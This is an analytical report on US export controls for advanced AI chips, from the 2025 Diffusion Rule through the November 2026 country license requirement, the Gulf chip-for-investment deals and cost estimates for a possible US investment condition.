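The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used most of these methods at once. It required a license for AI chips going anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement for three groups of countries, which commentators called tiers:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Companies based in these countries could receive chips there without a numerical limit.
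- The middle tier contained most other countries, from India and Israel to Poland and Switzerland. BIS capped how many chips each could receive.
- The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, including China, where BIS would presume denial.

Each middle-tier country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country used up its allowance, then refuse them. A government could double its country's allowance by signing a security agreement with the United States.

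Three exceptions let buyers receive chips outside the country caps. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the cap. A company based in the top tier could apply for approved-buyer status and then build data centers in middle-tier countries without separate licenses. It could keep no more than 7 percent of its AI compute in any one of those countries and no more than 25 percent outside the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company based in the middle tier could apply for a different status, which allowed it chips equivalent to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027 if it met the security standards.

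The rule limited the share of its chips that a company like Microsoft could keep in a country like Brazil, which would not be necessary just to prevent smuggling. These limits were meant to keep most of the world's AI compute, and with it the training of leading models, in the United States and allied countries. For the same reason, the rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models.

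Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American companies without making anyone safer, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Union complained that the rule divided its single market by putting ten of its 27 members in the top tier and leaving out the rest, including Poland and Portugal. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, the Commerce Department said that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier.

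The diplomatic objection was stronger than the one about Chinese suppliers. Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand at home in 2025, so few countries could have replaced 50,000 Nvidia chips with Huawei's. But friendly governments could see from the tiers that the United States trusted them less than their neighbors, and the caps would have limited even buyers under no suspicion. The exemption for small orders also left room for smuggling, because ten front companies could each have ordered 1,700 H100s in a year without a license.

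### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would later publish a formal rescission and a replacement. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department rescinded it 18 months later.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Commerce Department should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

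In decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO held on May 12 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule under the act, so the department had to submit it before it could take effect. The holding did not cover the planned rescission, which was not yet a final action. The department had published two versions of its announcement, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that it had only begun the process.

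The department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, as agencies routinely do. It cited earlier GAO decisions that changes in immigration enforcement were not subject to the act. GAO replied that those changes had not altered people's legal rights and duties, whereas this policy set aside a whole system of licenses and exceptions for everyone. The department had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal matter.

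The decision had little practical effect because, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, GAO can't force BIS to enforce a license requirement. Still, anyone who shipped AI chips to Malaysia without a license was breaking a rule that GAO considered legally in effect. They were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule, and GAO said that promise could not formally take effect until Congress received it. The November 2026 rule ended this by removing most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped the control on model weights and several license exceptions but kept an exception for chip manufacturing.

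### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

The same confusion put the headquarters test in doubt. BIS introduced the test on November 17, 2023, in a part of the EAR that deals with end users. It covered both the stronger chips in 3A090.a and the weaker ones in 3A090.b. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the stronger chips into its new worldwide license requirement, and four months later BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

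If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered H100s in the summer of 2025, an exporter could have concluded that the sale needed no license. The old text requiring one was gone, and its replacement was part of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. This gap, if it existed, covered only the more advanced chips, because the text requiring a license for weaker ones had stayed in place. It was also limited to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where sales had not needed a license based on destination alone before the Diffusion Rule.

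On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that any gap existed. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion Rule and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. BIS said exporters "should continue to seek BIS licenses" for sales to these companies, wherever the subsidiary was.

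BIS has the stronger legal argument. GAO had found less than three weeks earlier that the Diffusion Rule was still in effect, so the requirement was binding in its new place even if BIS had stopped enforcing the provisions around it. But exporters have a fair complaint about notice. GAO read the 2025 announcement as a policy covering the whole rule, and a company could reasonably have read it the same way. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear after the announcement which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

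BIS seems to have recognized the problem, because it allowed "bona fide operators" of existing data centers to keep using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice if they otherwise complied with the EAR. Rosenbaum and Levitt observed that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators" or give a date for further guidance. They advised exporters to investigate each customer's corporate structure and not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a safe harbor.

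The guidance also left Chinese companies free to rent chips that others owned. Before November 2026, BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion.

### The license requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement with a list of countries. It restored the pre-2025 requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

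The requirement also covers transfers within each of these countries, so a Malaysian company reselling its chips to another company in Malaysia may need a US license. The requirement depends on where the chips go, not on who pays for them. This matters most in Singapore, where many of Nvidia's customers handle invoices for chips they send elsewhere. If a trading company in Singapore buys servers for a site in Japan, the new country requirement does not apply, although the exporter still has to check the final user.

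The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS needs this power because a list based on past smuggling routes is always somewhat out of date, and smugglers can cheaply set up a new front company in a sixth country. The United States can also use the power to threaten other governments. The summary of the rule doesn't tie the power to any measure of diversion, such as the number of missing chips, so a government that wants to stay off the list can't tell exactly what it has to do.

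According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries depends on reports from the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Stan describes these reports as monthly. An American parent is easier to punish than a small foreign operator because US courts can reach its employees, executives and assets. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage, since they can order chips for Malaysia while their Malaysian competitors wait for a license.

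The BIS requirement took effect on November 19, three days after the government made the text public. There is a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Companies and governments can comment until January 19, 2027.

### How the five governments reacted

None of the five governments rejected the rule outright. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centers. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she told CNBC, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Singapore's government defended its reputation and its rule of law, and said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. It was asking US officials for details, and Indonesia was collecting views from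 industry.

Malaysia has the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said he would seek clarification about licensing and about services to third parties, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports. The ministry planned to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data center projects. But Johari disputed the premise, saying that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. (The evidence of diversion concerns individual companies, some of which are still under investigation.)

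Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that he would accept American conditions on American companies but not on anyone else, and would reject any condition that kept Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. The November rule's license requirement instead covers the supply of advanced chips to buyers in Malaysia, so Anwar appears to have been talking about a demand in his wider trade negotiations with Washington. His statement doesn't settle whether Malaysia would help enforce a US license refusal against a Chinese or Malaysian company.

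Brazil's inclusion on the list was a surprise, and BIS did not explain it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center. If that is right, buyers throughout Brazil now need licenses because of one foreseeable customer, not a smuggling route. The Brazilian government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that the requirement could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy, as well as private data centers that a tax program encourages.

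### Treating affiliates of listed companies as listed

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Exporters call this the affiliates rule, or the 50 percent rule. The rule adds listed companies' holdings together, so if one owns 30 percent of a joint venture and another owns 25 percent, the venture counts as listed. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

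For AI chips, the affiliates rule would cover only a few kinds of buyers that the headquarters test misses, such as a Singaporean joint venture that is half owned by a listed Chinese company but has no Chinese ultimate parent. The rule would mainly affect less advanced goods, which BIS restricts only for listed buyers. Its main burden is researching who owns each buyer, since ownership records in many countries are incomplete and an exporter that can't work out the percentages has to resolve the doubt or apply for a license.

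The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it under the trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce, which runs out on the same day. On November 9, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry attributing the decision to the latest round of trade talks.

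Unless BIS acts again, the affiliates rule will return in January without a new rulemaking. Exporters have to decide whether to pay for ownership research that they may not need. Using the rule in negotiations has also given listed companies more than a year to use the loophole, which is a serious drawback if the loophole is as serious as BIS said in 2025.

### One order under four sets of rules

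Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator orders 20,000 Nvidia B200s for a data center in Johor, and an American-owned company places the same order for the same site. Neither plans to serve Chinese customers, and the seller sees no red flags. At 36,000 TPP a chip, each order totals 720 million TPP.

| Rules | Malaysian-owned buyer | US-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, as written | License or approved-buyer status | License or approved-buyer status |
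| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | No license | No license |
| March 2026 draft | License | License |
| November 2026 rule | License | No license, but the exporter files reports |

Under the Diffusion Rule, the Malaysian operator's order would have used 91 percent of the country's three-year allowance. BIS would have begun refusing applications after fewer than 2,000 more B200s, unless Malaysia's government had signed a security agreement. The operator could have avoided the country cap by becoming an approved buyer, with its own limit equivalent to about 140,000 B200s by the end of 2027.

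An American company with approved-buyer status could have placed the order only if 20,000 B200s were no more than 7 percent of its AI compute, so it would have needed a total equivalent to at least 286,000 B200s. The largest cloud companies could meet that test. A smaller American company would have had to apply for a license and compete with Malaysian buyers for the same country allowance.

During the non-enforcement period, the seller only had to check the customer and the use, because Malaysia had not been on the older list of destinations. The March 2026 draft covered exports worldwide, so it would have required a license for both buyers again, but it would have applied its investment condition only to the largest purchases.

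The November rule is the only one of the four under which one buyer needs a license and the other does not. The Malaysian operator has to wait for a license, while the American company can take delivery as soon as Nvidia has the chips. The Malaysian operator could avoid the delay by letting an American cloud company own the chips and earning its money from the building and the electricity. A Chinese-owned operator at the same site would have needed a license under all four sets of rules, if BIS is right about the non-enforcement period.

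## The proposal to require investment in the United States

When a buyer needs a license, the US government can ask for something in return, usually security measures. In the March 2026 draft, the Commerce Department proposed also asking the largest buyers to invest in the United States, and cited its earlier deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia as the model.

### What the draft required at each size

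The Commerce Department never published the draft. The fullest account is by the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, based on a document Reuters had seen. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) also reported that the draft applied worldwide and would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Both news agencies warned that the text could still change.

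| Number of chips | Reported condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | A government-to-government assurance |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly also visits from US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers by the buyer's country, or security guarantees |

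The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption for small purchases, about 750 B200s a year, but the software was new. Front companies could still have bought small batches of chips and pooled them, though the software was meant to keep the chips from working as one machine. That would have made them much less useful for training a large model but still useful for running smaller ones.

The assurance would have affected far more buyers. BIS already asks for one in some difficult cases, but the draft would have made it a standard condition. A Polish cloud company that wanted 5,000 chips would have needed the Polish government to sign an assurance, however good the company's own security was.

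Only very large projects would have reached the top of the scale. With cooling and networking, 200,000 B200s draw roughly 400 to 500 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, and the chips alone cost around $7 billion. Their combined score of 7.2 billion TPP is about nine times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The reported thresholds count chips rather than TPP, so a buyer of 200,000 H100s would have faced the same condition for less than half the compute, and a fixed threshold would have let through more compute with each new generation of chips.

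The reports don't make clear who would have had to invest. Alper and Nellis wrote of "foreign nations", while some headlines referred to foreign firms. The difference hardly matters in the Gulf, where the same ruling families control the governments, the investment funds and the main AI companies. It matters a great deal in Germany or India, where the government can't order a private cloud company to build in the United States and the company can't commit public money.

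It is also unclear whether the 200,000-chip threshold would have applied to one order, one site, or everything a country bought. The reported condition on visits applied to "installations", which suggests single sites, but Alper and Nellis also described the government deciding how many chips to give each country. If officials had counted by site, a buyer could have avoided the investment condition by building two data centers of 150,000 chips each. One company's order could have depended on what its competitors had already bought if officials had counted by country.

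Investment was only one of two options. Alper and Nellis reported a requirement for investment or security guarantees, and the Reuters reporter Freifeld used the same wording when the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. A country with well-protected data centers could have offered guarantees instead of investing if the choice was left to buyers, but if the department chose, it could have demanded investment even from a buyer whose security it found satisfactory. The guarantees would presumably have had to go beyond the assurances that smaller buyers already had to give, but how far beyond is unknown.

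The draft did not bring back the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. It would also have left the rules for blacklisted countries such as Russia unchanged, so its main effect would have been on friendly countries. Alper and Nellis thought it would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments, and Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that its purpose was to gain leverage over allies.

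### Two weeks in interagency review

The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February. On February 26, a notice appeared on the website of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that coordinates the review of new rules. It gave little more than the title, "AI Action Plan Implementation". The title refers to the administration's July 2025 AI plan, which called for exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

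Reuters and Bloomberg described the proposal on March 5. The Commerce Department confirmed on X the same day that it was discussing new rules but denied that they would resemble the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it had "successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements" and that officials were discussing how to formalize that approach.

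The department had a point, since the reported draft had no country tiers or fixed caps. But the draft would have been stricter than the Diffusion Rule for the closest US allies. A Japanese company would have needed a license even for chips it used in Japan, then an assurance from its government, and, for a large enough project, either investment or guarantees.

An update to the website on Friday, March 13, showed that the review had concluded and the department had withdrawn the measure. The update gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A US official told Reuters, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," and said all the reported discussions had been preliminary.

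A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to pursue AI supremacy while protecting national security. This is one anonymous person's inference, but it fits what happened later, when the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule. The administration could still pursue the idea, because an agency can withdraw a rule from review and submit a new version at any time.

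### The UAE's promise to match its own data centers

The Gulf deals were possible because buyers there still needed licenses after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The US government could withhold chips from buyers in the United Arab Emirates, but not from those in Spain or Malaysia. A worldwide license requirement would have let it withhold chips from buyers in all three countries.

In March 2025 the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in fields that included AI, energy, biotechnology and manufacturing. The two countries reached an agreement specifically about AI on May 15, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The UAE's central promise, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*, was to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as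 those in the UAE". It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion.

Under this matching rule, the more data center capacity the UAE built at home, the more it had to match in the United States. On the same day, the two presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest outside the United States. At current power needs, 5 gigawatts could run two million chips or more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, so matching the whole campus would take $250 billion to $300 billion of construction in the United States. But the word "finance" is vague, and the White House published neither a schedule nor a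 method for counting a shared project.

The plan gave American companies a large role in Abu Dhabi too. G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus and run it with US partners. The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. They also said they would tighten the checks on who could use it. The UAE would get the buildings, the jobs and some of the computing power, while American companies would control much of the rest.

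### The licenses that followed

The chip exports lagged well behind the announcements. In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the deal had stalled, partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its American investments first. Days later Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved some Nvidia sales, after the UAE had made concrete plans to match them dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. These two reports are the best evidence that officials treated investment as a condition of the licenses rather than a goodwill gesture.

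The first approvals were for American companies' own data centers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licenses in September to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, or their equivalent. The department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not list investment among the conditions. Any spending the UAE had promised was therefore a matter between governments, outside the published terms of the license.

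The approval for G42 covered 35,000 chips, less than a tenth of the more than 400,000 such chips that the campus's first gigawatt could hold. That was also well below the level at which the March draft would have asked for investment. If the Commerce Department meant to formalize the Emirati deal, it proposed to ask other countries for investment only when exports were much larger than those in G42's first license.

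In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* does not give the number of chips. It gives 2026 as the expected start date for the campus's first 500 megawatts and describes G42's trial of a system to let US partners monitor the chips.

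The embassy also traces the security side of the deal to 2024, before Trump returned to office. When Microsoft agreed that April to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a UAE company, the two companies worked with both governments on an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, with binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The Trump administration kept the idea of assurances and added a demand for UAE investment in the United States.

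### License-free chips for listed buyers in the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the license requirement for selected buyers in the UAE and moved the country from two restricted groups into Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of close US allies. The regrouping also made it easier to export military equipment, satellites and some other goods to the UAE.

For AI chips, joining the allies' group did not change much by itself. BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted only buyers on a new list, which it set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*:

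- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment qualifies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list, but intermediaries don't have to be. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42, which had been authorized for 35,000, no longer has a cap. BIS's restrictions on particular users and uses still apply, including the November restrictions on renting compute to Chinese companies.

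Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. For the broader exception covering military and other sensitive goods, BIS says it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including whether the applicant can comply with the rules and has done so in the past.

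The rule does not require buyers to invest. In describing the two countries' relations, BIS values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. The gap is too large for two years of new projects to explain, so the higher figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of holdings.

The closest thing to a reward for investors is the treatment of MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's US data center program. MGX is not on the list, but BIS says it intends to review favorably any license applications involving the fund for chips and servers going to the UAE. BIS doesn't explain why, and MGX's American investments are an obvious possible reason, but the fund is also close to the UAE's leadership, which the US government had other reasons to please.

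Those other reasons were mostly military. BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, including its part in a recent US operation, and its status as a Major Defense Partner. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also emphasized the country's growing importance to US strategy toward Iran. This makes the UAE an awkward model for a worldwide rule. Few countries can offer both a trillion-dollar pledge and military help in the Gulf, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to BIS's decision.

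### What G42 has to do by April 2027

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. BIS says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply again through the ordinary process for joining the list.

BIS does not define "US company". G42 might only have to set up a holding company in Delaware, or it might have to move its headquarters or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. A Delaware holding company would make it easier for US courts to assert jurisdiction over the business but could leave the same people in charge, while a majority sale would put an important Emirati company under American control.

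The binding text is also stricter than the explanation. The two approvals expire automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American by then. On a literal reading, G42 could do everything BIS asked and still lose its place on the list if the bureau failed to act. BIS would probably publish a notice, but the deadline gives it one more chance to bargain.

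This condition requires more than the March draft did in one respect. A country that financed a data center in Texas to meet the draft's terms would still own its AI company at home, whereas G42 may have to change its nationality, at least on paper, to keep receiving chips without a license. If G42 refuses and BIS rejects its new application, it can still apply for a license for each shipment, as it did before July.

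### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's investment pledges drew more attention than the UAE's, but it received less favorable terms. It pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States in May 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington that November. These pledges were general. They included some data center projects, such as the Saudi company DataVolt's plan to spend $20 billion on AI data centers and energy in the United States, but the White House did not announce a Saudi promise like the UAE's to match domestic capacity.

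The main Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Nvidia announced at the time that it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips for Humain's first project. The Commerce Department approved exports to Humain in November, the day after the crown prince met Trump at the White House. The approval covered up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent, the same limit as G42's, with the same kind of security and reporting requirements.

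The US government also required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to the document that Alper and Nellis described. The March draft seems to have drawn on both deals. Humain's 35,000 chips would have fallen in the range where the draft called for the kind of assurance Saudi Arabia had given. The investment condition for the largest purchases looks more like the UAE's matching promise, but it doesn't include the UAE deal's formula.

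The terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia have since diverged. The July rule applies only to the UAE, and the November rule kept a license requirement for the country group that includes Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's Humain still has to apply for approval, while the UAE's G42, for now, does not. The size of a country's pledge doesn't explain its terms very well, because Saudi Arabia's pledge was also vast. But Saudi Arabia lacked the UAE's specific promise on data centers, its long preparation on security, and its military relationship with Washington.

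### Chips and investment in trade agreements

The administration has also included chips and investment in the same trade agreements without making one depend on the other. In their joint statement of August 2025, the United States and the European Union said the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and that European companies were expected to invest $600 billion in the United States by 2028. The EU also planned to adopt security requirements like the American ones to keep technology from leaking, and the United States would try to ease chip exports once those requirements were in place.

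At $35,000 each, $40 billion would buy more than a million chips. If the March draft had taken effect, European buyers might have had to offer investment or guarantees for chips that the EU had already agreed to buy, depending on whether officials counted chips by site or by country.

The January 2026 deal with Taiwan used a formula to tie access to the American market to investment. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the new semiconductor tariffs during construction. A government can administer such a rule because it knows what the company is building and how much it imports. The March draft, as reported, contained nothing as exact, and it would have offered American chips in return for investment, rather than access to American customers.

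### The November rule and Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The investment condition did not return in the November 2026 rule. Neither the summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes one. BIS threatens other countries with penalties for tolerating evasion, not for failing to invest.

The rule did, however, recreate the conditions that made the Gulf deals possible. Buyers in Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries now need licenses, as Emirati buyers did in 2025, so their governments have a reason to ask Washington what would speed up approval. BIS could take investment into account without a new regulation, as it did in its bargain with the UAE. There is no public sign that it has asked any of the five for money. Most of them have less to spend than the UAE, with Singapore the clearest exception.

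On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, Trump made a different proposal at a White House news conference. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, then added that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump called it a breaking story and admitted he had not yet told his own officials. Trump did not say how the tax would work, which companies would pay it or when it would start. He singled out a proposed data center in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow.

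Like the March draft, Trump's threat aimed to bring data centers to the United States, but it targeted American companies instead of foreign buyers. The draft would have let foreign buyers build at home if their countries also invested in America or gave guarantees. Trump offered American companies no such exchange. He justified the threat by saying that China would otherwise "take all of them", although US authorities can supervise a data center that Microsoft or Google owns in Finland more easily than most.

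The threat to tax all data centers abroad is also hard to reconcile with the privileges Trump's administration had just given American companies, because the tax would penalize them for using those privileges. The November rule favors American-owned data centers in the five countries over local ones. The July rule gives eight American companies chips in the UAE without a license, and Trump attended the unveiling of a campus that the two governments had reserved largely for such companies.

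Another difficulty is local opposition. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that many American communities no longer want data centers. Trump urged them to accept the projects and bargain with the developers ("make them pay your community"). The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the House had not yet voted on it. Foreign investors would face the same local opposition, whether or not their investment was required.

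Essaid (2026) suggested in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about US policy could give the Gulf's own technology companies an advantage. If a tax kept American cloud companies out of Abu Dhabi, G42 might take over some of their planned capacity. But G42 would need chips for it, and its license-free access to them runs out in April.

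## Measuring and enforcing an investment condition

The Commerce Department withdrew the March 2026 draft before publicly defining the investment condition. A revived proposal will have to specify who must invest, what counts as investment, how much is required, when it is due and what happens if it isn't made. The amount required of a single buyer can vary fivefold depending on the method of measurement alone.

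### Who owes the money and what counts

A rule could place the obligation on the company that operates the data center, on its ultimate parent or on a government. An obligation on the operator is easy to enforce while the operator wants more chips. But developers often set up a separate company for each data center, and that company may own nothing else and never apply for chips again. Placing the obligation on the ultimate parent avoids this problem and stops a group from splitting its order among subsidiaries. If a government owes the money and doesn't pay, BIS can respond only by refusing chips to companies that may have done nothing wrong. A drafter could hold the parent responsible and let its government, or anyone else, invest on its behalf.

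The US government has used the term "investment" broadly. In its list of $200 billion in deals with the UAE, the White House describes a $14.5 billion order for Boeing aircraft as a commitment "to invest". The list also includes $60 billion of oil and gas production with Abu Dhabi's national oil company. A $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma is the list's clearest example of Emirati money building something in the United States. If purchases counted as investment under a chip rule, a buyer could meet a one-for-one requirement just by paying Nvidia for the chips.

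Loans can lead BIS to count the same project twice. Suppose an Emirati fund puts $3 billion of equity into a $10 billion data center in Texas, and a Saudi bank lends the other $7 billion. If BIS credits each of them with the whole project, $10 billion of construction would satisfy $20 billion of investment obligations. BIS can avoid this by crediting each party only with the cash it puts in. It would also need to set a minimum loan term, because a one-year loan to a large cloud company is a cheap way to comply. Purchases of shares from an existing owner shouldn't count, since they don't add a data center.

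New construction is the easiest kind of investment to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains how the research group estimates a site's power capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then compares the result with permits. BIS could do the same without relying on the buyer's accounts.

### What a buyer of 200,000 chips would owe

A foreign company that wants 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which come in racks of 72, would need 2,778 racks. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an analysis based on recent purchase orders, puts the price of a rack at just under $5 million and its power draw at 132 to 140 kilowatts. Connecting a rack to the network and putting it into service adds about $680,000. These are prices for small orders, so a buyer this large would probably pay less.

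At 140 kilowatts each, the racks draw 389 megawatts. The brokerage Bernstein assumes that racks account for about 78 percent of a data center's load, with cooling and other equipment using the rest, according to *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a summary of Bernstein's cost model by the Chinese news service 财联社. The whole site therefore needs about 499 megawatts. Bernstein puts land, buildings, power equipment and cooling at $12.7 billion per gigawatt.

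| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 2,778 × $5.0 million | $13.9 billion |
| Putting the racks into service | 2,778 × $0.68 million | $1.9 billion |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | 0.499 GW × $12.7 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Total | | $22.1 billion |

Other estimates range widely around this total. Epoch AI's figure from late 2025, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, implies about $17 billion. Nvidia's own figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt implies $25 billion to $30 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares Nvidia's figure with a lower one from Bernstein. The equipment price can be checked against an actual order. The data center company IREN agreed to pay Dell $5.8 billion for GB300 chips and related equipment for about 200 megawatts of computing load, as TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion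 IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* (2025) reported. At that rate, equipment for the 389 megawatts of racks in this example would cost about $11.3 billion.

Now suppose the buyer has to match its foreign data center one for one in the United States. The table uses Bernstein's costs for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7.

| What has to match | How the buyer complies | US investment |
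|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Matches the price of the racks | $13.9 billion |
| Dollars | Matches the full cost of the foreign site | $22.1 billion |
| Megawatts | Builds the site and lets a tenant bring the chips | $6.3 billion |
| Megawatts | Builds the site and fills it with Rubin chips | $19.7 billion |
| Number of chips | Installs 200,000 Google chips | $12.5 billion |
| Number of chips | Installs 200,000 Rubin chips | $30.8 billion |

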